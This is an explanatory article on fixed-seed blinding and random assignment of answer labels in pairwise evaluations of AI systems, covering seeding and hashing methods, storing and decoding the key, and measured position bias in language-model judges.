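# Fixed-seed blinding and random assignment of system labels in pairwise AI evaluations

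## What is a blinded pairwise evaluation?

A blinded pairwise evaluation compares two AI systems by showing a judge their answers to the same question and asking which is better, without revealing which system wrote which answer. Evaluators repeat this over many questions and report how often each system won. The method suits tasks with no answer key, such as writing summaries, legal memos or medical advice, where one answer can be clearly better than another even though no program could mark either right or wrong. A *system* may be a model on its own or a model together with its prompt and tools, and the *judge* may be a person or another language model.

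### One comparison from start to finish

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel et al., 2026) describes an evaluation in which 149 American physicians judged answers from four systems in June 2026. The systems were OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians, and three general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One question was which laboratory tests a patient needs every year after bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. A program chose two of the four systems at random and randomly assigned their answers to the headings Answer A and Answer B, in identical formatting, so Answer A could come from a different system on the next question. The physician read both answers and compared them on accuracy and four other qualities, choosing one of five verdicts for each, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much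 better".

Each answer appears in a *slot*, which is left or right on the screen, or first or second when a language model reads both answers in one prompt. The anonymous name over an answer is its *label*. The *allocation* is the full set of decisions about which system's answer gets which label and slot for each question. The *key* is the stored table of the allocation, which the judge can't see until the verdicts are in. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a test of programs that write literature surveys, used such a key. The researchers labelled the competing manuscripts A, B and C, changed the mapping from topic to topic, stored it separately, and kept it from the evaluators until they had submitted their rankings.

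Computers usually get the randomness for an allocation from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed arithmetic recipe that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence with no obvious pattern. The same recipe and the same seed give the same sequence every time. Here is a recipe small enough for pencil and paper: multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11. Take two systems, X and Y, and let a number below 8 put X under label A, while 8 or more puts Y there. With invented verdicts, four questions might go like this:

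| Question | Number | Label A (first slot) | Label B (second slot) | Verdict | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | X | Y | A | X |
| 2 | 1 | X | Y | B | Y |
| 3 | 8 | Y | X | B | X |
| 4 | 11 | Y | X | tie | neither |

X has two wins and a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, its *win rate* is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. Without the key, the letters (one win for A, two for B) don't show which system did better. Starting the recipe again from 7 produces the same key, while starting from 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6, and a key in which Y is labeled A only on question 1.

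A seed reported in a paper may be unrelated to how the labels were assigned. Feng and colleagues fixed a seed of 42 for the general-purpose models, but it controlled the random sampling of the models' text and did not determine which answer was labeled A. A seed used this way is a *generation seed*, while the seed that produces the key is an *allocation seed*.

Published win rates also need careful reading because evaluators treat ties differently. Feng and colleagues report that, on accuracy, physicians preferred Gemini to Claude 28.5% of the time and Claude to Gemini 26.4% of the time. Neither figure includes ties. Counting each tie as half a win raises Gemini's win rate to about 51%. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of workplace tasks, counts every tie as a full success in one of its headline figures, the 47.6% it gives for Claude Opus 4.1 against human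 professionals.

A pairwise evaluation asks which of two answers is better, rather than how good each one is, partly because people's standards change. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a question, get answers from "Model A" and "Model B", vote, and learn the models' names only afterwards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of its votes on pairs of models that had not changed. During 2024, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Pairwise comparison ranks answers without grading them, so the winner may still be poor. It also takes more work as systems are added, since ten systems already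 make 45 pairs.

### What the letter A settles

Replacing a system's name with "Answer A" serves several purposes, each of which guards against a different kind of favouritism.

The letter hides from the judge which system wrote the response. Otherwise, a person who pays for one chatbot, or has read that another is the best, may score that chatbot higher. Language models have a similar bias called self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. Hiding the name may not be enough to prevent self-preference.

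The letter usually also determines the reading order, since A comes first. A judge that tends to favor one position, regardless of which answer is there, has *position bias*. Both people and language models show this bias.

A judge can also favour a label itself, regardless of which answer comes first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) separated this bias from position bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed every pair to three judge models in both orders. They then renamed the assistants in the prompt and repeated the test. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, had seemed to favour the first answer heavily, but most of that preference disappeared after the renaming, so much of it had been a preference for the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's verdicts barely changed.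 *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, also lists position bias separately from token bias, a tendency to favour words or symbols that were frequent or prominent in a model's training.

In many evaluations, the response labelled A always comes first. Randomly assigning the systems to A and B then spreads any favouritism towards a letter or a position evenly across both systems, but the verdicts can't be used to tell which of the two the judge favoured. That distinction matters for fixing the judge, but not for ranking the systems.

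### Two safeguards, and why one is not enough

Hiding the author and shuffling the order are separate safeguards, and both are much older than AI. Blinding means not telling people which treatment is which when knowing might influence them. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised medical trials, credits its first use in an experiment to Benjamin Franklin. He blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, and so showed that it was a sham. Random assignment means letting chance decide which treatment goes where, so that nobody's habits or wishes can affect the choice.

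In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow used both blinding and randomization in a paired comparison. They pressed a weight on a subject's finger, made it slightly heavier and then lighter again, or the reverse, and asked which had happened. Behind a screen that hid every movement, the operator took the order from the colour of the next card in a shuffled pack, then laid the card face up or face down to record whether the answer was right. The pack held twelve cards of one colour and thirteen of the other, and Peirce and Jastrow found that the subject had unconsciously begun to count each kind and answer accordingly. This weakened the protection of the random order, which depends on the subject being unable to predict it.

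If an evaluator hides the systems' names but always shows system X's answer first, a judge that favours the answer it reads first will still give X extra wins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that this is a practical danger. With ChatGPT as the judge, they could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, look considerably better than ChatGPT by changing only the order of the answers.

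If an evaluation shuffles the order of the answers properly but shows the systems' names, position bias helps each system about equally often. Favouritism towards a name does not even out, because the name appears with the answer in either position. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets visitors choose two models by name and compare them side by side, but according to its *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the public ranking. Votes cast after the site has revealed the names do not count either.

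### How the practice spread

Much of the current practice goes back to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. It introduced MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and reported on Chatbot Arena, which had gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. It also examined language models as judges and found that they had faults, including position bias. Zheng and colleagues had instructed the judges in the prompt to avoid position bias and not to favour the names of the assistants. The judges still showed both biases, which is a good reason to build the protection into the procedure instead of relying on the prompt. The paper proposed two ways to do this. An evaluator can call the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and award a win only when the same answer wins both times. The evaluator can also assign positions at random, which Zheng and colleagues called the more aggressive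 approach and thought effective at large scale. They used the double call in their own experiments.

Blind voting by the public then grew quickly. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported more than 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena*, and the site, later renamed LMArena, has since reported tens of millions of comparisons covering more than 400 models. In 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues used the method with professionals for GDPval, asking them to compare unlabelled work from their own occupations, such as documents, slide decks and spreadsheets, some produced by models and some by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes GDPval results, describes a form of the evaluation in which the grader sees only the task and two deliverables.

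The precautions are still necessary even though models have improved. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) finds a clear position bias in all four judge models it tested.

### Who can be blinded

The word "blinded" doesn't specify who was kept unaware. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 200 medical trials reported as double blind. The survey found 18 different combinations of blinded people, and about one trial in five had not blinded the participants, the carers or the data collectors. The guide therefore asks authors to state which groups were blinded. In a pairwise evaluation, the people who could be blinded are the judge, the person who prepares the material, and the analyst.

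A blinded pairwise evaluation must at least hide from the judge which system wrote each answer. Preparing the answers for judging gets less attention, although it often involves a lot of work. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) stripped published human papers of their templates, fonts and layouts before experts rated them alongside machine-written ones. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left style and content alone, and warn that graders may sometimes have recognised the model. Someone who prepares the answers knowing which system wrote each one can tidy one more carefully than the other, or find a reason to drop an awkward question. Clinical trials face a similar risk when staff know the next assignment while they are still enrolling patients. The CONSORT guide says different people should draw up the random sequence and apply it. Where one person must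 do both, it recommends locking the list away even from them. An AI evaluation can often avoid the problem by having a program prepare the answers, as Feng and colleagues did with a display system that gave both answers the same look.

Analysts also choose which ratings to exclude, which subgroups to report, and when a difference is worth mentioning. Feng and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and replaced the systems' names with random codes before they began it. Their main analysis excludes 18 ratings that physicians submitted in under ten seconds. This rule is sensible, but it would be more suspect if the analyst had known which system it helped. The study was still not independent of the companies in it. OpenEvidence, whose product ranked first, ran the survey and collected the data, though it followed a plan agreed with the outside authors.

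Evaluators can also check whether the blinding held by asking the judges to guess which system produced each output. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians each compared five pairs of medical case reports, one written by an AI system and one published, in random order, and guessed which was the AI's. Of the 32, 26 guessed correctly in at most three of their five pairs, which the study counts as failing to identify the AI's report consistently. The expected number would also be 26 if every clinician had guessed by tossing a coin. Five pairs are too few to detect a clinician who guesses only somewhat better than chance, so the share of correct guesses across all 160 pairs would be a more sensitive test.

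## How are answers assigned to labels, and what is recorded?

A short program can assign the labels with a virtual coin toss for each question, which takes one line of code. The program must also match each answer to the right question and each verdict to the right system. A mistake in this matching can spoil the result without causing an error message.

### The procedure

For two systems, X and Y, the steps are:

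1. Freeze the answers. Save both systems' answers before assigning any labels, along with a checksum of each file (a short code calculated from the contents, which changes if anyone edits them).
2. Join the two sets by question ID. The ID should be a permanent name stored as text, such as "tax-017". Row numbers shift when someone deletes a row, and a spreadsheet may turn the ID 007 into 7.
3. Derive a number for each question from the allocation seed and the question's ID.
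4. Draw the order. If the number is even, X's answer becomes A, and if it is odd, Y's does.
5. Build the judge's prompt from the question and the two labelled answers, leaving out file names and anything else that could identify a system.
6. Store the key somewhere the judge can't read it.
7. Collect the verdicts, which can be A, B, tie, or invalid if the program can't interpret the judge's reply.
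8. Decode each verdict by looking up the letter in the key.
9. Check that every question has exactly one A and one B, and that they belong to different systems.

In pseudocode:

```
X = load("answers_x")        # frozen, indexed by question ID
Y = load("answers_y")
stop unless X and Y have the same IDs, each exactly once

for id in X:
    number = first 8 hex digits of SHA256(seed + "|" + id)
    if number is even:  key[id] = {A: "X", B: "Y"}
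    else:               key[id] = {A: "Y", B: "X"}
    prompt[id] = question[id] + answer A + answer B

stop unless every key[id] holds X once and Y once
save key where the judge cannot read it
verdict = judge(prompt)

for id in X:
    if verdict[id] is A or B:  winner[id] = key[id][verdict[id]]
    else:                      winner[id] = verdict[id]

win rate of X = (wins of X + ties / 2) / (wins of X + wins of Y + ties)
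```

SHA-256 is a hash function, a published procedure that turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text gives the same number on every computer, but changing one character gives a number with no visible relation to the first. The vertical bar between the seed and the ID is needed because, without it, seed 1 with question 12 and seed 11 with question 2 would both produce the text "112", and so the same toss.

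In larger evaluations, the hashed text needs to include more than the question's ID. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals from four models in each of 200 research contexts, giving six pairs per context and 1,200 in all. If an evaluator hashed only the context's ID, all six pairs would share one random draw. Adding the two systems' names, always in alphabetical order, gives each pair its own draw. The text also needs the judge's name if each judge is to get a separate draw. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) had five models rank one another's answers and drew a new order for each judge. In *Emergi-PersonaOS*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a program that plays a television character. Each version answered three times in each test situation, and three evaluators rated each set of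 answers under independently drawn labels. Each situation therefore needed nine draws, so the hashed text would have to include the sample number and the evaluator as well.

### Five questions, from draw to win rate

The draws in this example come from pairwiseLLM, an R package that prepares pairs of writing samples for a language model to compare. One of its functions randomly keeps or swaps the order of each pair in a table. In the documentation's example, which uses seed 123, the draws for the first six rows are swap, keep, swap, keep, keep, swap. Before the function runs, sample S01 comes first in all six rows because of how the program lists the pairs, so without the random swaps a judge would have read S01 first every time.

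Here are the first five draws, applied to systems X and Y with invented verdicts. "Keep" puts X under A.

| Question | Draw | Label A | Label B | Verdict | Winner | Points for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swap | Y | X | B | X | 1 |
| 2 | keep | X | Y | B | Y | 0 |
| 3 | swap | Y | X | tie | neither | ½ |
| 4 | keep | X | Y | A | X | 1 |
| 5 | keep | X | Y | A | X | 1 |

X has 3.5 points out of 5, a win rate of 70%. A program that skips decoding and counts every win for A as a win for X gives 50% here. Its result will usually be close to 50% however good X is, because X is labeled A about half the time. A program that decodes the labels the wrong way round gives X 30%.

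Both mistakes are easy to catch before paying for any judging, by replacing the judge with a dummy that always answers A. X's decoded win rate should then equal the share of questions on which X is labeled A, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. A program that doesn't decode will report 100%, and one that decodes backwards will report 40%. This test can't catch a key that doesn't match the prompts. A second test can, using a marker word added to all of X's answers and a dummy that picks whichever answer contains it. X should win every time.

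### One stream of draws, or one seed per question

pairwiseLLM takes a single seed for the whole table. A program that works this way starts one generator and gives the first draw to the first row, the second draw to the second row, and so on. Every label then depends on how many rows come before it.

Suppose that after the judging in the example, the evaluator finds a mistake in question 3, deletes it, and runs the program again from seed 123 to rebuild the key. Question 4 now receives the third draw, a swap, and question 5 receives the fourth, a keep. Question 5's labels happen to stay the same. On question 4, the judge saw X under A, but the rebuilt key has Y there, so X's win is counted for Y. The correct win rate over the four remaining questions is 75%, but the rebuilt key gives 50%. In a long list, deleting one question changes about half of the labels after it. Sorting the list differently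 or adding a question at the top has the same effect. The program gives no warning, because the new key is valid even though it doesn't match the labels used in the judging.

Hashing the seed together with the question's ID is the better default because each label then depends only on those two values. The evaluator can delete question 3, add fifty questions next month, or split the work among several computers without changing any existing label.

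The drawback of separate tosses is that they don't guarantee an even split. With 100 questions, anywhere from about 40 to 60 swaps would be normal. An evaluator who wants exactly half can sort the questions by their hash values and swap the first half of the list. Deleting a question then changes the label assignment for at most one other question.

pairwiseLLM also offers strict alternation, which keeps the first pair, swaps the second, keeps the third, and so on. The split is even but the pattern is easy to predict. A person who judges the pairs in sequence could pick it up, much as Peirce and Jastrow's subject unconsciously counted the cards. A language model that receives each pair in a separate prompt has no sequence to notice, but alternation can still line up with a pattern in the questions. If every odd-numbered question is easy and every even-numbered one is hard, X will have label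 A on all the easy questions and none of the hard ones.

### Deriving the seed from the answers

A program can also compute the toss from the answers themselves. Arize published *Pairwise Evaluator* as an example for Phoenix, its software for testing AI applications. The example compares a system's output with a reference answer. The Python version joins the two texts with a vertical bar, applies SHA-256, takes the first eight hexadecimal digits, and swaps the answers if the resulting number is odd. The calculation uses neither an allocation seed nor a question ID.

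This is convenient because the function needs only the two texts. The same pair always produces the same prompt, so a program can reuse a stored reply instead of paying for a new one. Arize's current documentation uses the same method with a newer judge model, gpt-6-luna.

When the seed is a hash of the answer text, editing an answer can change the order. If a developer corrects one typing error and runs the comparison again, the two answers change places half the time. If the verdict changes too, the developer can't tell whether the correction or the new position was responsible. A seed based on the question's ID keeps the order the same, so only the text differs.

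Repeated answers cause a different problem, because the same two texts always appear in the same order. If the system answers "Yes" to forty yes-or-no questions and the reference is always "No", all forty pairs get the same order instead of being randomized separately. An evaluator who suspects that the order mattered also can't try another assignment, because there is no seed to change.

| Event | One stream from one seed | Hash of seed and question ID | Hash of the two answers |
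|---|---|---|---|
| A question is deleted | About half of the later labels change | No other label changes | No other label changes |
| The list is sorted differently | About half of the moved questions' labels change | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |
| An answer is edited | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | That question gets a new toss |
| The same two answers recur | Separate tosses | Separate tosses | The same order every time |
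| The evaluator wants a second allocation | Change the seed | Change the seed | Not possible without altering the method |

Arize also publishes the example in TypeScript, with a simpler hash. The hash starts at 5381 and, for each character, multiplies the running total by 33 and adds the character's numeric code. If the final total is odd, the program swaps the answers. Arize describes this hash as not cryptographically strong but distributed well enough to balance the answer orders across a dataset.

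That is probably right for long answers, but the method is weaker than it looks. Multiplying by 33 never changes whether a number is odd or even, so the swap depends only on whether the sum of the character codes is odd or even. Adding a full stop (code 46) to an answer never changes the order, while adding an exclamation mark (code 33) always reverses it. The function also works badly for hashing question IDs. The codes of the digits 1 to 9 are consecutive, so questions q1 to q9 will alternate between swap and keep. Changing the seed won't help much, since it can only leave every label as it is or reverse them all. SHA-256 avoids this and takes no extra effort.

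### Software that breaks a fixed seed

Python's built-in `hash()` function is the wrong way to turn a question's ID into a number for assigning labels. According to Python's *Command line and environment*, a random value seeds the hashes of text unless the user sets the variable PYTHONHASHSEED to a fixed integer. The hashes stay the same within one run, so the program passes its tests, but in a new process the same IDs hash to different numbers and about half of the labels change. If the evaluator saved the verdicts but not the key showing which system had which label, the key is lost.

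Python's *random* module provides a safe alternative. It accepts text as a seed and uses all of it, so `random.Random("123|q017")` creates a separate generator for question q017. The module ignores the sign of an integer seed, so 7 and −7 give the same sequence. Since Python 3.11, it no longer accepts a seed such as the pair `(123, "q017")`.

A seed can also give different results after a Python update. Under Python's compatibility rules, `random()`, which returns a fraction between 0 and 1, will keep producing the same output from the same seed if the seeding method is compatible. Most of the functions built on it, including the one that shuffles a list, may change between versions. For example, when a user reported a seeding bug, Hettinger (2017), in *random.seed version=1 behavior*, replied that the seeding was consistent and that the code of `randint()`, which picks a random whole number,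 had changed to correct a slight imbalance. He closed the report as "not a bug". Writing the toss as `random() < 0.5` is therefore safer than shuffling the two answers. Even within one version, Python's two functions for random picks, `choice()` and `choices()`, typically give different sequences from the same seed.

NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, has a narrower guarantee. Under its *Compatibility policy*, users should get the same numbers if they make the same calls in the same order, with the same build of the library, in the same environment and on the same machine. The recommended generator, `default_rng`, may change in a feature release. Requesting five numbers one at a time may also give different results from requesting all five at once, although the policy describes such differences as rare. An older generator, `RandomState`, is frozen, so the developers won't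 correct even its errors. Recording "seed 123" without the library and its version may therefore not be enough to rebuild a key.

Parallel calls can also change the label assignments between runs, even with a fixed seed. Judging hundreds of pairs one after another is slow, so programs often send several to the judge at once. Suppose eight workers share one generator, and each takes the next draw when it starts a new question. The generator produces the same sequence as before, but which question gets which draw depends on how quickly the earlier replies arrived. Python guarantees a repeatable sequence only when a program isn't running multiple threads. An evaluator can avoid the problem by assigning every label before sending the first prompt, or by giving each question its own generator.

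### Saving the order

Storing the key protects against all of these faults because the evaluator never has to regenerate it. Some published code doesn't store it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) includes a function that swaps two answers when `random.random()` is 0.5 or more, calls the judge, decodes the winner, and returns the verdict. The function sets no seed and keeps the order only in a temporary variable, which is discarded when the function finishes.

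The decoded winner is correct, so a user may not notice that the order is missing. But without it, nobody can later check whether the judge tended to favour the first answer, and a reader can't tell which system a comment such as "Response 1 is more accurate" refers to. Returning the order with the verdict solves both problems and takes one more line of code. Setting a seed at the top of the program would make the tosses repeatable only while the calls run one at a time.

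Arize's example records, beside each verdict, which position the judge chose and which position the system's output was in, so a reader can check the decoding question by question.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model, also randomises the order of the answers by default. Before drawing an order, it checks for an earlier verdict on the same instruction and the same two answers. If it finds one, it returns that verdict without calling the judge model. A second run may agree perfectly with the first because it reuses the first run's verdicts, so a log should mark reused verdicts. When the two answers are identical, AlpacaEval gives each half a win.

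### Keeping the key from the judge

A judge can sometimes work out the key without seeing it, most obviously from file names. *Deep Academic Survey* compared three systems on 21 topics and two systems on another nine. It removed method names from the manuscripts and from anything that identified the files, and it shuffled the order of the topics. *Everything but the Software* (2026), which used a language model to rate AI-written software, gave each packet of material a random identifier and shuffled the order of submission. If the packets had arrived grouped by system, their order could have revealed which system each came from, despite the random identifiers.

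Judges that can use tools need more care, because a model that can open files could find the key in a neighbouring folder, perhaps by accident. The judge in *Everything but the Software* ran through a separate program that disabled the discovery of tools and settings and checked that the connection had no tools.

With human judges, the main question is who can open the mapping file. Khan stored the mapping separately and made it inaccessible during the evaluation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes stricter controls on access in a trial that assigned people, rather than answers, to work with either language models or the internet alone. An independent statistician uploaded the allocation table directly to a research database that hid the assignments, and the study staff had no access to the table. The staff also mixed the two groups' laboratory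 samples before assessment so that a sample's timing would not reveal its group.

The trial's organisers registered their seeds in advance. In an AI evaluation, the seed needs as much protection as the key until the verdicts are recorded, because anyone with the seed, the program and the list of questions can quickly rebuild the key. Locking up the key achieves little if the seed is stored with the code in a shared folder.

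### Decoding and checking

Decoding should come before any analysis. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of judge reliability, first decodes each verdict from a slot to the content in that slot, then uses only the decoded verdicts to analyse the effect of order. Ties and invalid replies remain separate outcomes.

Failed replies should be recorded separately from ties because they don't show that the judge found the two answers equal. In Arize's example, a win for the system scores 1 and a loss scores −1, while a tie, an empty answer and an unreadable verdict all score 0. Suppose a system has 60 wins and 20 losses, and the judge's other 20 replies are unreadable. The average score is 0.4, the same as with 20 real ties, which corresponds to a win rate of 70% if a tie counts as half a win. Without the unreadable replies, the win rate is 75%. The example labels failures "missing" or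 "invalid", so an evaluator can count them, but the average alone doesn't show them.

Leaving out failed responses can also make the results misleading. Khan excluded cases in which a model produced no response and acknowledged that this could bias the selection. If a system tends to fail on difficult questions, excluding its failures means it is judged on easier ones. The evaluator should decide how to treat missing answers before seeing which system wins.

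After restoring the versions' names, Fu and colleagues used a program to check the labels and the number of versions in each unit. They excluded units with missing or duplicated labels from the results and recorded them as failures. Running the same check before judging as well would catch allocation faults while they can still be repaired without losing data. When an evaluation shows each pair in both orders, the second prompt also needs a check, because a bug that sends the same prompt twice could look like a judge that never changes its verdict. In *What Proves You Wrong*, a program verified that the contents of A and B had been swapped in each of the 1,200 reversed pairs.

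Evaluators sometimes have to rebuild a key from its seed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a blinded review in which a clinician answered 70 questions about AI-written medical notes. Some questions concerned disagreements between two automated judges, and the clinician didn't know which judge had given which verdict. A program had built the question pack from seed 20260809, but the researchers had not kept the answer keys with the clinician's answers. They recovered the keys by rerunning the program's draws with the same seed and source files.

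The researchers had also revised the pack before the clinician saw it, which can change every later random draw. They therefore compared each recovered key, item by item, with the headings and text printed in the pack. This comparison makes the recovery convincing, because the seed alone could not show that the rebuilt keys belonged to the pack the clinician had used.

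## How strongly do judges favour a position, and what does random assignment do about it?

Some judge models change their verdict on about a quarter of questions when an evaluator swaps the order of the two answers, and others on more than half. Random assignment keeps this position bias from helping either system. But it can't recover the verdicts the judge would have given without the bias, so the win rate ends up closer to 50%.

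To measure position bias, an evaluator shows the judge every pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. Suppose a judge that must name a winner compares two systems this way on 100 questions. It picks the same system both times on 60 questions, the first slot both times on 30, and the second slot both times on 10. The *flip rate*, F, is the share of questions on which swapping the answers changes the winner, here 40%. The bias is towards the first slot, which the judge picked on 30 of those 40 questions.

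A judge that is allowed ties can also pick a winner in one order and call a tie in the other. Below, a "flip" is a change of winner from one system to the other, and "order disagreement" includes both flips and changes between a win and a tie.

### Flip rates from 24% to 53%

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four open-weight models summarise 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025. Four judge models then compared the summaries in pairs, with six pairs per article. Each judge evaluated all 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner every time.

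The researchers first had to reduce the effect of length, because the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons between first drafts. They had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, set at one tenth of the article's length. The longer summary then won only 57% of the time, and position became the main problem.

They also tried two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the two summaries:

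| Judge | Article | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 8% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11% | 12% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52% | 1% | 53% |
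| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7% | 26% | 33% |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes before them and the second when it comes after. The exception is GPT-4o-mini with the article before the summaries. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with only one layout would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which slot it generally prefers.

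Some flips are random. When Zarei and colleagues sent GPT-OSS-120b the same prompts again, it changed 12 to 15% of its verdicts. With the article last, its flips were also split almost evenly between the two slots, as they would be if they were random. GPT-4o-mini changed fewer than 3% of its verdicts on identical prompts, so position accounts for nearly all of its 46% flip rate.

### Why the rates differ so much

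*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even wider range. On 1,120 pairs of answers, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was inconsistent 25% of the time, the small model Qwen3-4B 44%, and the older Llama3-8B 76%. These judges could call ties, and a win that became a tie counted as inconsistent, so the 76% is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 53%.

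One reason for the variation is how close the answers are in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues made an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from the same model. Inconsistency was roughly three times as high when the answers were closer in quality. Even the best judges they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Human judges had 33% inconsistency on the harder tasks.

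Position bias also varies between judges when the layout stays the same. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade a text by choosing from a list of five scores, each with a description. They rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each place, so an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 28% of the time and the last 17%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first 12% of the time and the last 31%, while GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both. Choosing a score is a different task from choosing between two answers, but the results show that not all models prefer whatever comes first.

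Some newer judges show much less bias. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the answers shown in a new random order each time. The answer in a given position ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on the position, where 20% would mean no bias. That spread is small, though with 15,000 rankings it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The five rankings of a question also largely agreed on the best answer, despite the different orders.

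GPT-5.4 was also fairly consistent in a pairwise test. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked it which of two crystals had the flatter electronic band, a feature physicists look for in diagrams of a material's electron energies. It saw 200 pairs in both orders and chose the same crystal both times on at least 172 of them. The tasks differ too much across studies to attribute the better consistency to newer models alone. Sana and colleagues, for example, included answers from a model without fine-tuning, which was clearly worse than the others.

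### Letting the judge call a tie

Offering a tie, on its own, increased order disagreement in six of the eight settings that Zarei and colleagues tested, even though a judge that can't separate two answers no longer has to guess. With GPT-5-mini and the article first, the share of pairs where the judge picked opposite winners in the two orders fell from 27% to 13%. But on another 26% the judge named a winner in one order and a tie in the other, so order disagreement rose to 39%.

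Adding the tie option also changed the verdicts of judges that hardly used it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie on only one of the 1,200 pairs, yet its order disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini called a tie in about 0.5% of its verdicts, but the share it gave to the first slot rose from 37% to nearly 60%, which reversed its bias. A flip rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply after even a small change in wording.

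Allowing ties worked better when the judge first had to write down its reasoning, a procedure the study calls reflection. The judge assesses each summary separately for informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner. It then uses these notes to compare the summaries on each criterion, and may call a tie. Combining reflection with the option to tie reduced order disagreement by 44 to 65% across the eight settings. Feng, Wang and colleagues found a smaller reduction in inconsistency, 16%, from asking judges to write their own criteria.

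The 44 to 65% reduction is measured against a weak baseline. Judging on each criterion with neither notes nor ties often produced more disagreement than asking only for an overall winner. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini had 82% disagreement in that baseline, 46% when asked only for an overall winner, and 36% when judging on each criterion with both notes and ties. Compared with asking only for an overall winner, judging on each criterion with both notes and ties had lower disagreement in seven settings and higher disagreement in one.

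Much of the remaining improvement came from ties. With both remedies, the judges called a tie in both orders on 51 to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner both times on only 9 to 29%. A judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless for comparing summaries. Disagreement also remained high on informativeness, where the judge has to weigh what each summary includes. The median was 43%, compared with 4% for fluency.

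### What random order does to the win rate

Suppose a judge picks the first slot on 40% of questions regardless of which answer is there. It decides the other 60% on merit, and system X wins 65% of those, which is 39% of all questions (0.60 × 65%).

If the evaluator always shows X first, X also gets the 40% that go to the first slot, and its win rate is 79%. If X is always second, it gets none of that 40% and its win rate is 39%. X can therefore look far better than its rival or clearly worse with the same judge and the same answers. With random order, X is first about half the time and gets about half of the 40%, so its win rate is 59% on average. Any single allocation will give a result somewhat above or below that, depending on the seed.

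In general, if *q* is X's win rate on the questions where the order makes no difference, then:

expected win rate = 50% + (1 − F) × (*q* − 50%)

In the example, this is 50% + 0.6 × 15%, or 59%. The formula doesn't include the direction of the bias because random order gives each system an equal chance of being in the favoured slot. The result would also be 59% if the judge always picked the second slot on those 40% of questions, or if it picked the first slot on half of them and the second on the other half.

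Random assignment therefore removes the bias towards one system but shrinks X's lead, here from 15 points to 9. On average, the system that wins more of the questions the judge decides consistently still leads. But a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance, and detecting 9 points takes about 2.8 times as many questions as detecting 15.

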